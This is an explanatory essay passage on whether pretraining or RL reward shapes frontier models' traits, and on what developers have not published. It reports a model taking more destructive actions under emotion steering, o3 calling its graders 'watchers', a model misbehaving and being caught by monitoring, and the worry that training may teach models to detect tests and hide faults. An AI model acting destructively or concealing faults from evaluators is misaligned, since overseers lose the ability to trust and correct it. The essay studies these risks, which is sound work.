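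Traits that training doesn't reward would be better evidence of pretraining's influence. When one of the agents in the July incident discovered the others, it wrote "OH MY GOD!" in its reasoning, which sounds like something a person would write and presumably didn't raise its score. Anthropic found that patterns of internal activity associated with emotions were mostly similar in the pretrained and finished versions of Mythos Preview, and that these patterns still affected the finished model's actions. Strengthening the patterns associated with feeling peaceful or relaxed made the model deliberate less and take more destructive actions. It's hard to see why anyone would have rewarded that connection, so it may well be left over from pretraining.

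The o3 training run changed the model's private vocabulary. The model came to use words such as "watchers" and "scoreboard" for whatever might be grading it, often in sentences that hardly anyone would write. So a long run can also change traits that developers never meant to reward.

### What developers have not published

A developer could separate the effects of reward and starting point in a large run by training two differently pretrained models with the same RL and measuring the grader gap throughout training. Suppose one model began with a gap of 5 points and the other with 30. If both ended near 60, the reward would have been enough to predict the result. If they ended at 40 and 75, we would also need to know where each one started, at least for a run of that length. Repeating each run with another seed would show whether a difference of that size could be chance.

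No developer has published such a matched pair of runs for its largest models. OpenAI and Anthropic describe some checkpoints but haven't released the full series, so outsiders can't apply a new test to an early stage of training. The two companies also haven't published the reward functions, so outsiders often can't tell whether a behaviour persisted despite earning less reward or because it earned more.

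Developers also select among models and training methods. OpenAI notes that when developers catch misbehaviour in deployment, they can turn it into a new test and then improve their models' scores on it. This could favour models that behave well or models that detect when they are being tested. METR found it reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved so openly, since OpenAI's monitoring caught the misbehaviour. It would worry more about a later model that showed far fewer faults, because evaluators who see only the finished model can't tell whether training removed the faults or taught the model to hide them.
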